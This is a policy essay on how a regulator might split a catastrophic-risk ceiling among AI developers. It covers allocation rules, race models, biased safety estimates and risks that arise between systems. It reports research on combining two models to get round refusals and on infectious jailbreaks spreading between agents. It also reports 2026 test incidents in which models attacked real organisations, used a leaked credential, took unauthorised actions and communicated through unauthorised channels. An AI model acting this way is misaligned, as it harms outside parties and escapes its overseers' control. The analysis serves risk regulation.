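To compare the possible rules, suppose that after five years the companies have used half of the 1%, and two more developers want to enter. The table also shows what happens if one of the original five splits in two at that point, or if a company doesn't use its whole share.

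| Rule | Two developers enter | One company splits in two | Part of a share goes unspent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | All seven get 0.071% for the next five years, where the original five expected 0.1% | Its two halves get 0.167% together instead of 0.1% | Total risk stays below 1% |
| Shares by use | They get nothing until they have users | Its halves divide the same share | Total risk stays below 1% |
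| First come, first served | They compete for whatever is left | Its halves gain nothing | Any company may use it |
| Tradable permits | They buy permits from other companies | Its halves divide its permits | The company sells or saves it |
| Equal shares with a 0.3% reserve | They get 0.07% each from the reserve | Its halves divide the same share | It returns to the reserve |

Equal shares are simple, but they give established companies a reason to oppose newcomers. When the sixth and seventh developers arrive, the allowance for each safety case falls from 0.005% to about 0.0036%. The original five then have to make their systems safer or release fewer of them. If they have already used up their shares, nothing is left for the newcomers unless the minister raises the ceiling.

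A company can also increase its allowance by splitting into several companies. The minister could prevent this by treating companies with the same owner as one and by making independent successors divide their parent's share. She would still have to decide how to treat a rival founded by a group of former employees, who might bring much of the old company's knowledge but none of its systems.

Bornstein and Bedi (2026), in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, argue against equal shares in a related context. They propose tradable allowances for the power that companies use to run their models, to save energy and help smaller firms. They think it would be unfair to give OpenAI, which has hundreds of millions of users, the same allowance as a small company such as Harvey AI, because OpenAI would have to turn users away.

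Their alternative follows the method of several carbon markets. Each company's allowance is

*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*,

where *O* is its output, *B* is a benchmark for the amount of pollution or power that a unit of output should require, and *C* is a factor that an authority can use to reward or penalise the company. For catastrophic risk, *O* might be the number of queries that a company's models answer and *B* an acceptable risk per query. The minister could use *C* to favour work with a large public benefit, such as medical research, but she would need some way to compare that benefit with the value of a coding assistant.

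This formula doesn't fix the total. If all the companies doubled their output, their combined allowance would rise from 1% to 2% unless the minister halved *B*. Catastrophic risk may also have little to do with the number of users, since one person with access to a dangerous model may be enough to cause a catastrophe. If the five companies had 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5% of all use, the largest would get 0.4% and the smallest 0.05%. With 40 cases each, the smallest company's limit per case would be eight times as strict as the largest company's. A newcomer with no users would get no allowance, so it couldn't release its first product.

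Bornstein and Bedi also describe grandfathering, in which a company's allowance is a fraction of its past emissions. A government worried about accumulating risk could shrink that fraction over time to lower the total. But applied to AI risk, grandfathering would give the largest allowances to the companies that had taken the greatest risks.

Under a first-come rule, the minister would approve cases until the 1% ran out, without reserving a share for any company. If each case carried a 0.1% risk, ten would exhaust the limit. At 20 cases a year, this would take six months, and nobody could deploy a new system for the next nine and a half years. The rule would reward companies for filing quickly rather than taking the time to make their systems safer. Releasing 0.1 percentage points of the limit each year would keep some for later, but companies would then race for approval every January.

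### Permits, prices and reserves

Tradable permits would let companies redistribute the risk themselves. The minister might issue 1,000 permits, each for a risk of 0.001%, and auction them or give them away. A company that could make its systems safer cheaply would sell its spare permits to one that would have to spend more to do so. If every risk estimate was correct, the total would stay at 1% and companies would spend less to meet it.

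Researchers have proposed permits of this kind for AI, but to limit quantities that are easier to measure than the chance of a catastrophe. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) describes a scenario by Larsen and colleagues called "Plan A", in which countries cap the total production of computing power and robots. Governments auction permits, let companies trade them, and pay the revenue to citizens. Companies would have to buy permits before building anything, so the payment would be harder to avoid than an ordinary tax. Bornstein and Bedi would give allowances away instead, because they fear that companies would otherwise move to countries without such costs.

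Trading is more dangerous when the quantity traded is an estimated risk. Suppose a company with a 0.2% share believes it needs only half of it and sells the rest to a competitor, which uses it. If the seller's true risk is 0.2%, the five companies together run a risk of 1.1%. Without the sale, the seller's error would have done no harm, because its true risk was within its share. Companies that underestimated their risk would also tend to have the most permits to sell. And a rich company could buy enough permits to keep its rivals out.

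Bornstein and Bedi would let companies save unused allowances for later years. The minister could permit the same for risk allowances within the ten-year period, subject to the yearly maximum, but should cancel any left at the end. Otherwise, companies could use allowances saved in one decade to push the total risk above 1% in the next. She should also avoid what Bornstein and Bedi call a credit programme, which gives each company a baseline and lets it sell credits if its risk stays below that. Each newcomer also gets a baseline, so seven companies with baselines of 0.2% could together run a risk of 1.4%.

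A government could also charge developers for risk without limiting the total. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes mandatory fees, paid to the government, that depend on each developer's estimated risk. The government would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers, and would score their answers with a method meant to reward honesty. The fees would help to pay for safety research. If a catastrophe would cause $1 trillion in damage, a fee equal to the expected damage would be $50 million for a case with a risk of 0.005%. Newcomers could always enter by paying, and a company would gain nothing by splitting into several. But the total risk would depend on how many companies were willing to pay, and no fee makes sense for extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate. The fees could give companies a reason to stay well below their shares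 of a fixed total, but they couldn't replace a limit on that total.

The minister could keep part of the total in reserve, as US states can when they divide a river's pollution load. With a reserve of 0.3%, the five companies would share 0.7%, or 0.14% each. Each company's 40 cases could then carry 0.0035% apiece. Two developers who entered halfway through the decade would need 0.07% each for 20 cases. This would leave 0.16% in the reserve without reducing anyone else's share. The original companies would face a stricter limit, but they would know it from the start.

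Equal shares with a reserve seem the most workable rule for a first attempt. They don't require measuring public benefit or creating a market that relies on doubtful estimates. The main drawback is that a small company with one cautious product would get the same share as a company serving half the world. The minister could use the reserve to correct the largest mismatches, though every company would then lobby for part of it.

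### Models that nobody can withdraw

These rules all assume that a deployment window can close, which is impossible once a company has published a model's weights. A three-month allowance is therefore far too small for such a model.

Suppose one of the five companies in the original example publishes a model after two years. It has used 0.04% of its 0.2% share, so it has 0.16% left. If the published model carries a risk of 0.005% every three months, the risk over the remaining eight years is 32 × 0.005%, or 0.16%. The minister would have to deduct all of this at once, and the company could not release anything else for the rest of the decade.

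The right deduction depends heavily on how the risk changes over time. If better software around the model raised its risk by 5% every three months, the total over eight years would be about 0.38%, more than twice what the company had left. If the risk halved every year, because defences improved and the model became outdated, the total would stay below 0.04%. Any risk from the model after the tenth year would count against the next decade's limit before any company had applied for a share of it.

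Publishing a model causes different problems under different rules for dividing the total. If shares depended on use, the minister would have no way to count queries to copies on private computers. Under a first-come rule, one published model could take up room that dozens of temporary deployments could have used. With tradable permits, the company would have to buy enough for the whole period in advance, and those permits could never return to the market. A company might also avoid the deduction for a published model by moving it into a subsidiary that planned no further releases, so the parent would have to remain responsible for the deduction.

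A reserve would help if the original estimate proved too low. Suppose the minister later raised her estimate for the published model from 0.16% to 0.32%. She could order a company to withdraw a system that ran on its own servers, but she couldn't withdraw a published model, so she would have to take the extra 0.16 percentage points from the reserve or from other companies' shares. She would also have to subtract the risk from models published abroad from the ceiling before she gave any company a share. If those models alone carried a risk of 1%, a limit on domestic developers could no longer keep the total below the ceiling.

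## What goes wrong when each developer judges its own share?

Under the minister's plan, each of the five companies may add up to 0.2% risk over ten years. In practice, each company usually estimates how much of this share its own systems use. It has a financial interest in using the whole share and in keeping the estimate low. Even without that interest, companies would make mistakes, and a single mistake by any of the five is enough to release a dangerous system.

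### Private gains and public losses

A company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose one of the five is worth $500 billion, and a catastrophe would cause $10 trillion in damage. Even if the company paid everything it had in compensation, a 0.1% chance of that catastrophe would cost its owners only $0.5 billion on average, and everyone else $9.5 billion.

Now suppose the company's planned releases would use its whole 0.2% share. It could halve the risk by waiting six months to improve its safeguards, but it would lose $2 billion in sales. The delay would save the owners only $0.5 billion on average, so they would rather release on time, even though the delay would be worth $10 billion to society as a whole. The company will leave part of its share unused only if it can reduce the risk by 0.1 percentage points for less than $0.5 billion. A start-up worth $1 billion would have even less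 reason to wait, since the same reduction would be worth only $1 million to its owners.

Stricter liability would not help in this example, because the company already pays everything it has. Liability works better for smaller accidents. If the damage came to $50 billion, the company could pay for all of it and would have good reason to prevent it. Trout's proposed fees avoid this limit because developers would pay them before anything went wrong. At $10 billion for each 0.1 percentage point of risk, the company would save far more in fees than it lost in sales, so it would wait. But the fee depends on the estimated risk, which gives the company a stronger reason to argue for a low estimate.

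A lesser incident can damage a company's reputation long before a catastrophe, and customers and employees may leave. Companies also sometimes hold back systems they could release, as OpenAI did when it scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. But outsiders can react only to what they see, and a rare catastrophe may come without a smaller incident to warn them.

### The race to be first

A company that waits six months may also lose its lead. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *µ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where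 *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and beating a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

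*s* = *µ* / (*e* × *n*).

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean less safety. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *e* at 1 and *µ* at 2, so that capability varies twice as much as safety can, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
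|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous because teams can tell when cutting safety will help them win. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival takes risks to stay ahead. When five teams don't know anyone's capability, not even their own, halving the enmity between them (*e*) lowers the risk from 60% to 20%.

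More teams usually increase the danger, but they can reduce it when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

The model is too simple for these percentages to serve as forecasts. It covers a single race in which only the winner's safety matters, whereas real companies release system after system and several can be dangerous at once. Its teams also know exactly how much risk they are taking. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) assumes that a disaster reduces every firm's payoff to zero, while *To regulate or not* (2019) assumes that only the developer who ignored safety suffers the setback. Neither model includes a public that bears most of the damage.

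A limit could help in the race model. If the minister could enforce a minimum for *s*, no team could get ahead by going below it. But that would work only if someone other than the team measured *s*.

A more recent model, in Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates racing from the problem of damage that developers don't pay for. Three laboratories start with AI that can automate machine learning engineering. If they race, they take 18 months to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they follow the common rule that is best for the three of them, they take 69 months. Gan assumes a 75% probability of catastrophe if they race, and the model gives 4.1% under the rule.

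Gan names two causes of this gap. Each company counts only its own loss from a catastrophe, and each wants the prize for arriving first. The share of the gap due to the race for that prize depends on which cause the calculation removes first. Averaged over both orders, the race explains 65% of the gap, or 44% if it carries a 25% risk instead of 75%. The inputs are illustrative, but if the split is roughly right, making companies pay for all the damage would leave much of the problem in place. One company slowing down would not solve it either, because in the model its rivals only partly follow.

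Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once. This differs from the earlier result about information because the teams in that model learn only how strong their rivals are, while Gan's laboratories can use each other's discoveries, so nobody can get ahead. A rule that made companies disclose their progress but not their methods might therefore make a race worse.

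In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In each round, players chose between safe development, which moved them one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. Unsafe choices raised a player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

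In an analysis that was not planned in advance, participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe development, although the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Volunteers in a game may behave differently from company boards, and their choices put nobody else in danger. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that larger private losses would be enough to slow a company that sees a rival pulling ahead.

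### The unilateralist's curse

Suppose the companies don't compete and care only about the public good. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that even people who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show why such disagreement is dangerous when anyone can act alone. For example, in 1859 the landowner Thomas Austin brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, expecting little harm. Many other people could have done so and had not, but it took only one optimist for rabbits to destroy large areas of farmland.

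In their model, *N* people each estimate the value of an action, with independent random errors, and act if their estimate is positive. If the true value is negative, each has some probability *p* of wrongly thinking it positive. As with the total risk from many systems, the chance that at least one of them acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. This chance approaches 1 as *N* grows, even though nobody is selfish and the errors are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. The most favourable estimate determines whether anyone acts, even if the group's average estimate is very accurate.

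Suppose the five companies have each built a similar system with a true risk of 1%, and the minister permits at most 0.1%. Each company's estimate is typically off by a factor of ten, so about two thirds of estimates fall between 0.1% and 10%. Half of the rest fall below 0.1%, so each company has about a 16% chance of wrongly clearing its system. The chance that at least one of the five does so is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%.

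The result depends heavily on who decides. The table compares the dangerous system with one whose true risk is 0.01%, well within the limit. Its figures assume that the errors are independent and that everyone has the same typical error.

| Rule for release | Chance that a system with a 1% risk gets out | Chance that a system with a 0.01% risk gets out |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five companies may decide | 58% | Almost 100% |
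| Any one may decide, but its estimate must be below 0.01% | 11% | 97% |
| One evaluator decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| A majority of five evaluators decides | 3% | 97% |
| The average of five estimates decides | 1% | 99% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

The average here is on a logarithmic scale, so an estimate ten times too high cancels one ten times too low.

The tenfold margin in the second row removes most of the curse without changing who decides. But it burdens individual companies, since one whose system has a true risk of 0.01% would fail the stricter test half the time. Bostrom and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by asking what a rational person should believe on learning that everyone else had decided against acting. In their example, each of two people should act only if their estimate of the action's value is at least 0.54 times the typical error, and each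 of four people only if it is at least equal to the typical error. If the same assumptions held for risk estimates that are typically off by a factor of ten, four companies would each need about a tenfold margin.

Giving one evaluator the final decision reduces the chance of a wrong approval from 58% to 16%. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, shows that even letting the tallest person decide would work nearly as well as the best individual thresholds. This rule doesn't correct the tallest person's own errors, and having a single regulator decide wouldn't correct the regulator's. Pooling several estimates works better if the evaluators don't all rely on the same flawed test. If companies could choose among five evaluators, they would look for the most lenient one, and the chance of a wrong approval would return to 58%.

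Requiring unanimous approval causes the opposite error. When any one of five evaluators can block a system, the most pessimistic estimate decides the outcome, and the group rejects the safer system 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, objects that people who act alone may do more good than harm, and notes that even Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly support a rule against such action. The objection is weaker for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe, because nobody can undo a catastrophe, while a company can still release a safe system later if other companies were too cautious.

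### How a limit encourages low estimates

The 58% figure assumes that errors are unbiased, but a company near the limit has a reason to prefer assumptions that put its risk estimate under it. Suppose it estimates a 20% chance that a capable criminal tries to misuse its model, a 10% chance that he then gets past the safeguards, and a 6% chance that he then causes a catastrophe. The product is 0.12%, so the company has to wait. If it changes the last figure to 4%, the product is 0.08%, and it may release the model. The company can do this without lying, because it could hardly distinguish 4% from 6% on the evidence.

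Even a modest bias has a large effect when combined with the curse. If the five companies in the example also made their estimates three times too low, each would wrongly clear the dangerous system 30% of the time, and the chance that at least one did so would rise from 58% to 83%.

A company that gives no figure avoids the argument. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, by the research group SaferAI, describes how this can hide the real disagreement. Two people may argue about whether a safeguard is sufficient, then discover that both expect a 5% chance of disaster but only one finds that acceptable. SaferAI suspects that some developers already make such estimates privately, and that the race leads them to estimate too low.

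In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers later scored the public commitments in twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%.

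None of the twelve expressed its risk tolerance as a probability combined with a severity, and every company scored below 25% for defining one. Some did describe the harm they wanted to avoid:

| Company | Harm described | Accepted probability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Death or grave injury of thousands, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain kinds of misuse | None |
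| Meta | Specific outcomes, such as widespread economic damage from fraud | None |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | None |

Without a probability, nobody can tell whether a company has stayed within its risk budget. No company showed in advance that its safeguards would keep the remaining risk below its own tolerance, and none set a measurable target for its protections against misuse, such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

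The scores cover written commitments, not what the companies do, so a careful company with a vague framework would score badly. They also reflect SaferAI's view of good risk management, and SaferAI helped write one of the frameworks, by the Emirati company G42. Anthropic published a new version of its framework in February 2026, too late for the researchers to assess. The absence of a stated probability is less open to dispute than the scores, because anyone can check for it.

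Public scoring uses reputation to correct this. The SaferAI researchers cite evidence that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their standing affects recruitment or relations with regulators. They also warn that scoring may reward promises made for show. xAI, for example, released its model Grok 4 without the report on test results that it had promised in its framework. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework, which is very little for a company worth $500 billion. Such fines also encourage companies to make vague promises, which are harder to break.

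When a developer publishes its risk estimate, outsiders can at least criticize it. SaferAI points to nuclear power, where early risk estimates were poor but led experts to publish their methods and improve them under outside scrutiny. That took years, and AI developers racing each other may not have that long.

### Dangers missing from the estimate

A company's honest estimate of its risk can still be too low if it covers only the dangers the company has thought of. This is Collman, Rogero and Brewer's main criticism of the five frameworks they reviewed, which they argue imply more confidence than anyone could justify. Their review is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), but the views in it are their own.

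First, the frameworks often treat a model's test results as its true ability. But a model that doesn't show a dangerous ability in a test may still have it, because later improvements might bring it out or the model might be hiding it. None of the frameworks adequately allows for this possibility.

The second reason is that companies list the risks they can foresee instead of estimating the total. Anthropic, for example, promised in its framework to make a compelling case that it had examined every substantial threat. But it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not yet understand the danger well enough. Collman and colleagues argue that a poorly understood risk should be given a wide range of estimates rather than left out.

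Such omissions can easily determine whether a system meets the limit. Suppose the known dangers add up to 0.08%, and there is a 1% chance that the tests missed a dangerous ability. If that ability would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the possibility that it was missed adds 0.05 percentage points and raises the total to 0.13%, above the 0.1% limit.

The frameworks that Collman and colleagues reviewed date from December 2023 to March 2025, and companies have since changed some of them. But SaferAI's study found the same gap, with all twelve companies scoring 10% or less for finding new kinds of risk. Collman and colleagues have less support for their explanation of why the gaps exist. They say it is no coincidence that companies leave out figures that might alarm investors and politicians, but admit they can only guess at the mixture of motives and honest mistakes behind the omissions.

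To address this problem, Clymer and colleagues propose a "risk case", in which outside experts argue that a system is dangerous. They cite the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who observed that safety arguments often omit important considerations and that evaluators may not notice. The outside experts would look for these omissions. Clymer and colleagues want regulators to fund expert groups so that at least as much skilled effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. The two sides would answer each other several times and meet in person, much as outside experts debate new medicines on the US drug regulator's advisory committees.

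In the earlier example, the opponents could ask why the company chose 4% instead of 6%, and add a threat that it had left out. This would make it harder to get biased estimates and omissions past an evaluator. But the opponents would need access to the model and to the company's test results. They might also exaggerate, since their task is to make the system look dangerous. The evaluator would then have to judge two partisan documents. Even a thorough debate would miss a danger that nobody had imagined, which is a reason to keep a margin of safety.

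A risk case also needs an evaluator who can act on it. SaferAI found that no company promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings, and that seven of the twelve frameworks did not mention internal audit. An evaluator whom the company pays and can replace has an incentive to accept a low risk estimate. An independent evaluator with the power to reject the case would face much less of that pressure, but could still misjudge a system and would have to rely on the company for much of the evidence.

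## Which risks arise between systems and appear in no single safety case?

Five honest and accurate safety cases can still leave out part of the total risk. The minister's upper limit on the total, the sum of the individual risks, holds only if every possible catastrophe counts against at least one system. But a criminal might cause a catastrophe by using two companies' models together, or a fault at a shared supplier might make several safe systems dangerous. If *q* is the probability of a catastrophe that no company has counted, the limit becomes

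total risk ≤ *p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ + *q*.

The total can therefore exceed 1% even if the five companies' shares add up to exactly 1%.

Clymer and colleagues' definition counts a system as a cause only if the catastrophe would have been unlikely without it. If a criminal needs two models in combination, both count, and both developers should include the danger in their safety cases. But the six-step method would miss this danger, because it covers only one developer's macrosystem. The definition also has a gap when models are interchangeable. Suppose the criminal needs a freely available model and any one of five similar commercial models. If one of the five companies had never released its model, he would have used another, and the catastrophe would have been almost as likely, so none of the five would have to include the danger.

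### Models that are safe only on their own

A commercial model may be safe because it refuses harmful requests, and a weaker model because it can't carry them out well. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) tested what happens when one person uses both. They split harmful tasks so that the stronger model did the difficult work that looked harmless, and the weaker model did the easy part that was openly harmful. The stronger model never produced anything harmful, and nobody had to jailbreak it.

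In their largest experiment, the researchers had models try to write working code with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, which gave 300 tasks. They paired three versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 with five freely available models from Meta and Mistral, and GPT-4 judged the results. They also tested each model alone, both in one step and with the task split in two, and the table gives the better of those two results for each model.

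| Harmful task | Weaker model alone | Stronger model alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed code (Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus) | 3.3% | 0% | 42.7% |
| Flawed code (Mistral 7B and Claude 3 Opus) | 24.3% | 0% | 49.7% |
| Hacking scripts (Mixtral 8x7B and Claude 3 Opus) | 10.8% | 1.5% | 21.5% |
| Explicit images in unrealistic settings (Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 3) | 2% | 0% | 30% |

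Llama 2 70B alone succeeded 2% of the time when it did the task in one step and 3.3% when it split it into two, so nearly all of the increase to 42.7% came from adding the second model. In another experiment, the models wrote posts to turn particular social media users against a politician, with GPT-4 simulating the users. Combining two models helped much more when the same posts had to sway two users at once.

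These results show how two models can be more dangerous together, but not that any pair could cause a catastrophe. The tasks were far less harmful than a catastrophe, and Mistral 7B was not very safe to begin with, since it wrote flawed code in about a quarter of its attempts. Jones and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge because having experts label 12,000 outputs would have cost too much, but this makes the exact percentages less reliable. They also didn't try hard to jailbreak the stronger models, and a good jailbreak might have worked better than a second model on some tasks.

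The experiments date from June 2024, and nobody appears to have published a replication with newer models. Jones and colleagues expect the danger to grow as both models in a pair improve, but their figures support this only partly. Paired with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B succeeded ten times as often as the 13B version, but the smallest version did better than the 13B one. As the weaker model in a pair improves, it may also need less help. Mixtral 8x7B was the best of the five at writing flawed code on its own, and adding Claude 3 Opus raised its success rate only from 25% to 31%.

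A competitor's release can therefore make a safety case wrong partway through its deployment window. Jones and colleagues want developers to keep testing a model for as long as it is in use, because each new system creates new combinations with those already available. The number of combinations also grows faster than the number of systems. Suppose 20 systems are in use, each with a 0.1% risk. Individually, they contribute up to 2% in total. They also form 190 pairs, and if each pair added 0.01%, the pairs would contribute up to another 1.9%.

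Most pairs probably add much less, because two models are useful together only if each can do something the other can't or won't. When the researchers paired Claude 3 Haiku with Claude 3 Opus, which usually refuse the same requests, the pair wrote flawed code 4% of the time, compared with 3% for Haiku alone. An evaluator could start with the pairs most likely to matter, such as a strong commercial model and a freely available one without safeguards.

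### Four companies and one testing contractor

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies confirmed that their models had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All four had used the same contractor, Irregular. It is an Israeli start-up with roughly 45 employees, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the incidents to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The company's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were connected. OpenAI (2026) also describes a test that should have been isolated and names Irregular as the contractor. Meta's spokesperson, quoted by Willison (2026), blamed a "misconfiguration by Irregular". Hindustan Times' *Gemini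 hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google confirmed Irregular had run its test too.

| Company | When the public learned of it | What its models broke into |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Systems of three organisations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One website |
| Meta | Early August | One outside service |
| Google | 18 September | Systems of three companies |

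Two other incidents that summer had different causes. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) also links Irregular to the attack on Hugging Face, but OpenAI says that attack was separate. In the other incident, the UK's AI Security Institute ran the test itself and had deliberately given the models internet access.

The damage was real but far from catastrophic. Anthropic reports that one model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's working data. Another model published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked this behaviour.

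Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that all the companies' disclosures concern one issue that began in a single test scenario. Anthropic instead describes three scenarios and three affected organisations. Irregular focuses on the scenario in which its staff invented a company name without realising that it matched a real domain. It says that different models attacked that domain and that the incident involved several of its customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each describe a similar case of mistaken identity, so one badly chosen name apparently led several companies' models to attack the same real business.

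If each of the four companies had written a safety case for its tests, all four could have claimed that Irregular's test environment was isolated. All four would have been wrong for the same reason, though an evaluator might have found their agreement reassuring. Irregular's tests also provide evidence about how dangerous a model is. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If that is too little time to discover a certain ability, every customer's safety case could omit it.

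Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, argues that four laboratories losing control of four models would indicate a problem with what the models can do, whereas one faulty test environment indicates a problem with managing suppliers. It would be wrong to treat the incidents as four independent failures, because one contractor's mistake exposed all these models to the same situation. But the harm also depended on how each model responded once it had evidence that a target was real, and the responses differed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs, while a newer research model stopped. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases, according to The Irish Times.

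### Advantages and dangers of common suppliers

Sharing one contractor also helped the companies discover the problem. Anthropic began reviewing its tests on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. On 27 July it told Irregular what it had found, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. With four separate contractors, one mistake would probably not have affected all four companies, but a warning might have taken longer to reach them.

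A company would also have struggled to find such a rare fault on its own. Anthropic found it in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a company that checked 10,000 runs would have had roughly a 65% chance of finding nothing. A contractor that can compare several customers' records is more likely to find the fault, but this only helps if it looks for the fault and tells everyone affected.

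Different companies' models can have the same weaknesses even if the companies don't use the same contractor. The companies may train on the same web pages, including pages that somebody has deliberately altered, and use similar methods to teach models to refuse harmful requests. Jones and colleagues note that people have developed jailbreaks on freely available models and then used them against commercial ones. They also cite earlier research suggesting that models tend to fail together, and that deploying them side by side makes those failures worse.

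A shared cloud provider is another possible common cause. If three of the minister's five companies ran their monitoring software on the same provider's servers, one outage could stop the monitoring at all three. Each company might correctly estimate the risk from losing its own monitoring but not consider that its competitors would lose theirs at the same time. But a common provider could also shut down all three companies' systems quickly in an emergency, so whether sharing a supplier raises or lowers the total risk depends on what the supplier does. The minister would at least need to know which suppliers the companies have in common.

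### Agents from different companies in one network

The UK institute's test showed how one company's agent can use something another company's agent has done. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations, and investigators counted 19 such actions. OpenAI attributes two to its GPT-5.6 Sol and the others to another laboratory's models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions in the test.

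In one of the two OpenAI cases, GPT-5.6 Sol used an access credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. This is a small example, but a test of either model alone could not have produced it, and it would be hard to include in either company's safety case. The other laboratory would have to predict what its agent might leave behind, and OpenAI would have to predict what its agent might find.

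*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from February 2025, covers such interactions more generally and divides their failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Delivery robots that block each other's way would be miscoordinating, since they have no reason to oppose one another. Bidding agents that learn to keep prices high would be colluding. The report also lists seven factors that make failures more likely, including network effects and agents' inability to trust each other's commitments. Its case studies include coordination failures in driving, and falsehoods and bias that spread through networks of AI systems.

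An infectious jailbreak, an input that makes an agent misbehave and pass the same input on to other agents, could also spread between companies. Clymer and colleagues discuss it as a danger within one developer's macrosystem. That developer could argue that its agents don't all have the same weakness, that it monitors messages between them, or that it would isolate infected agents in time.

These arguments can be correct for each company and still fail for all of them together. To take invented numbers, suppose an infected agent passes the jailbreak to an average of 0.9 agents at its own company and 0.6 at other companies. If five companies each test only their own agents, each will correctly find that an outbreak among them dies out after infecting about ten. But across the whole network, each infected agent infects an average of 1.5 others, so each round of infections is 50% larger than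 the last. The thirtieth round would contain about 190,000 new infections if there were enough agents left to infect.

Some infections might stay hidden for a while before agents start to misbehave, and Clymer and colleagues consider these the most dangerous. A company could isolate its agents as soon as it noticed a problem, but by then they might already have infected agents at other companies. Those agents could then reinfect the company's systems after it had cleaned them up.

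It is uncertain how readily agents from competing companies would deliberately cooperate. OpenAI found that its models communicated through unauthorised channels during the Hugging Face incident. The models shared a developer and were working on related tasks, so the incident is only weak evidence about agents from different companies. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring how much better groups of 10, 100 or 1,000 agents do dangerous research than a single agent. Such a test could include several companies' agents, but the companies would have to give the testers access.

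### Changes that no single release causes

Harm can also build up slowly. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool to read X-rays, another to order medicines and a third to plan operations, each from a different company. Each developer argues that its tool is safe because trained staff can take over if it fails. This is true when the first tool arrives, but after several years the staff may be too out of practice to do all three jobs during a long outage. The tools together would then have removed the protection that each safety case was right to rely on when it was written.

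A safety case is a poor way to detect this loss of skill, which may be too slow for anyone to notice in a three-month deployment window. Withdrawing one company's tool would not restore the staff's skills. A renewal review could find the problem, but only if the evaluator checked over several windows whether staff could still take over.

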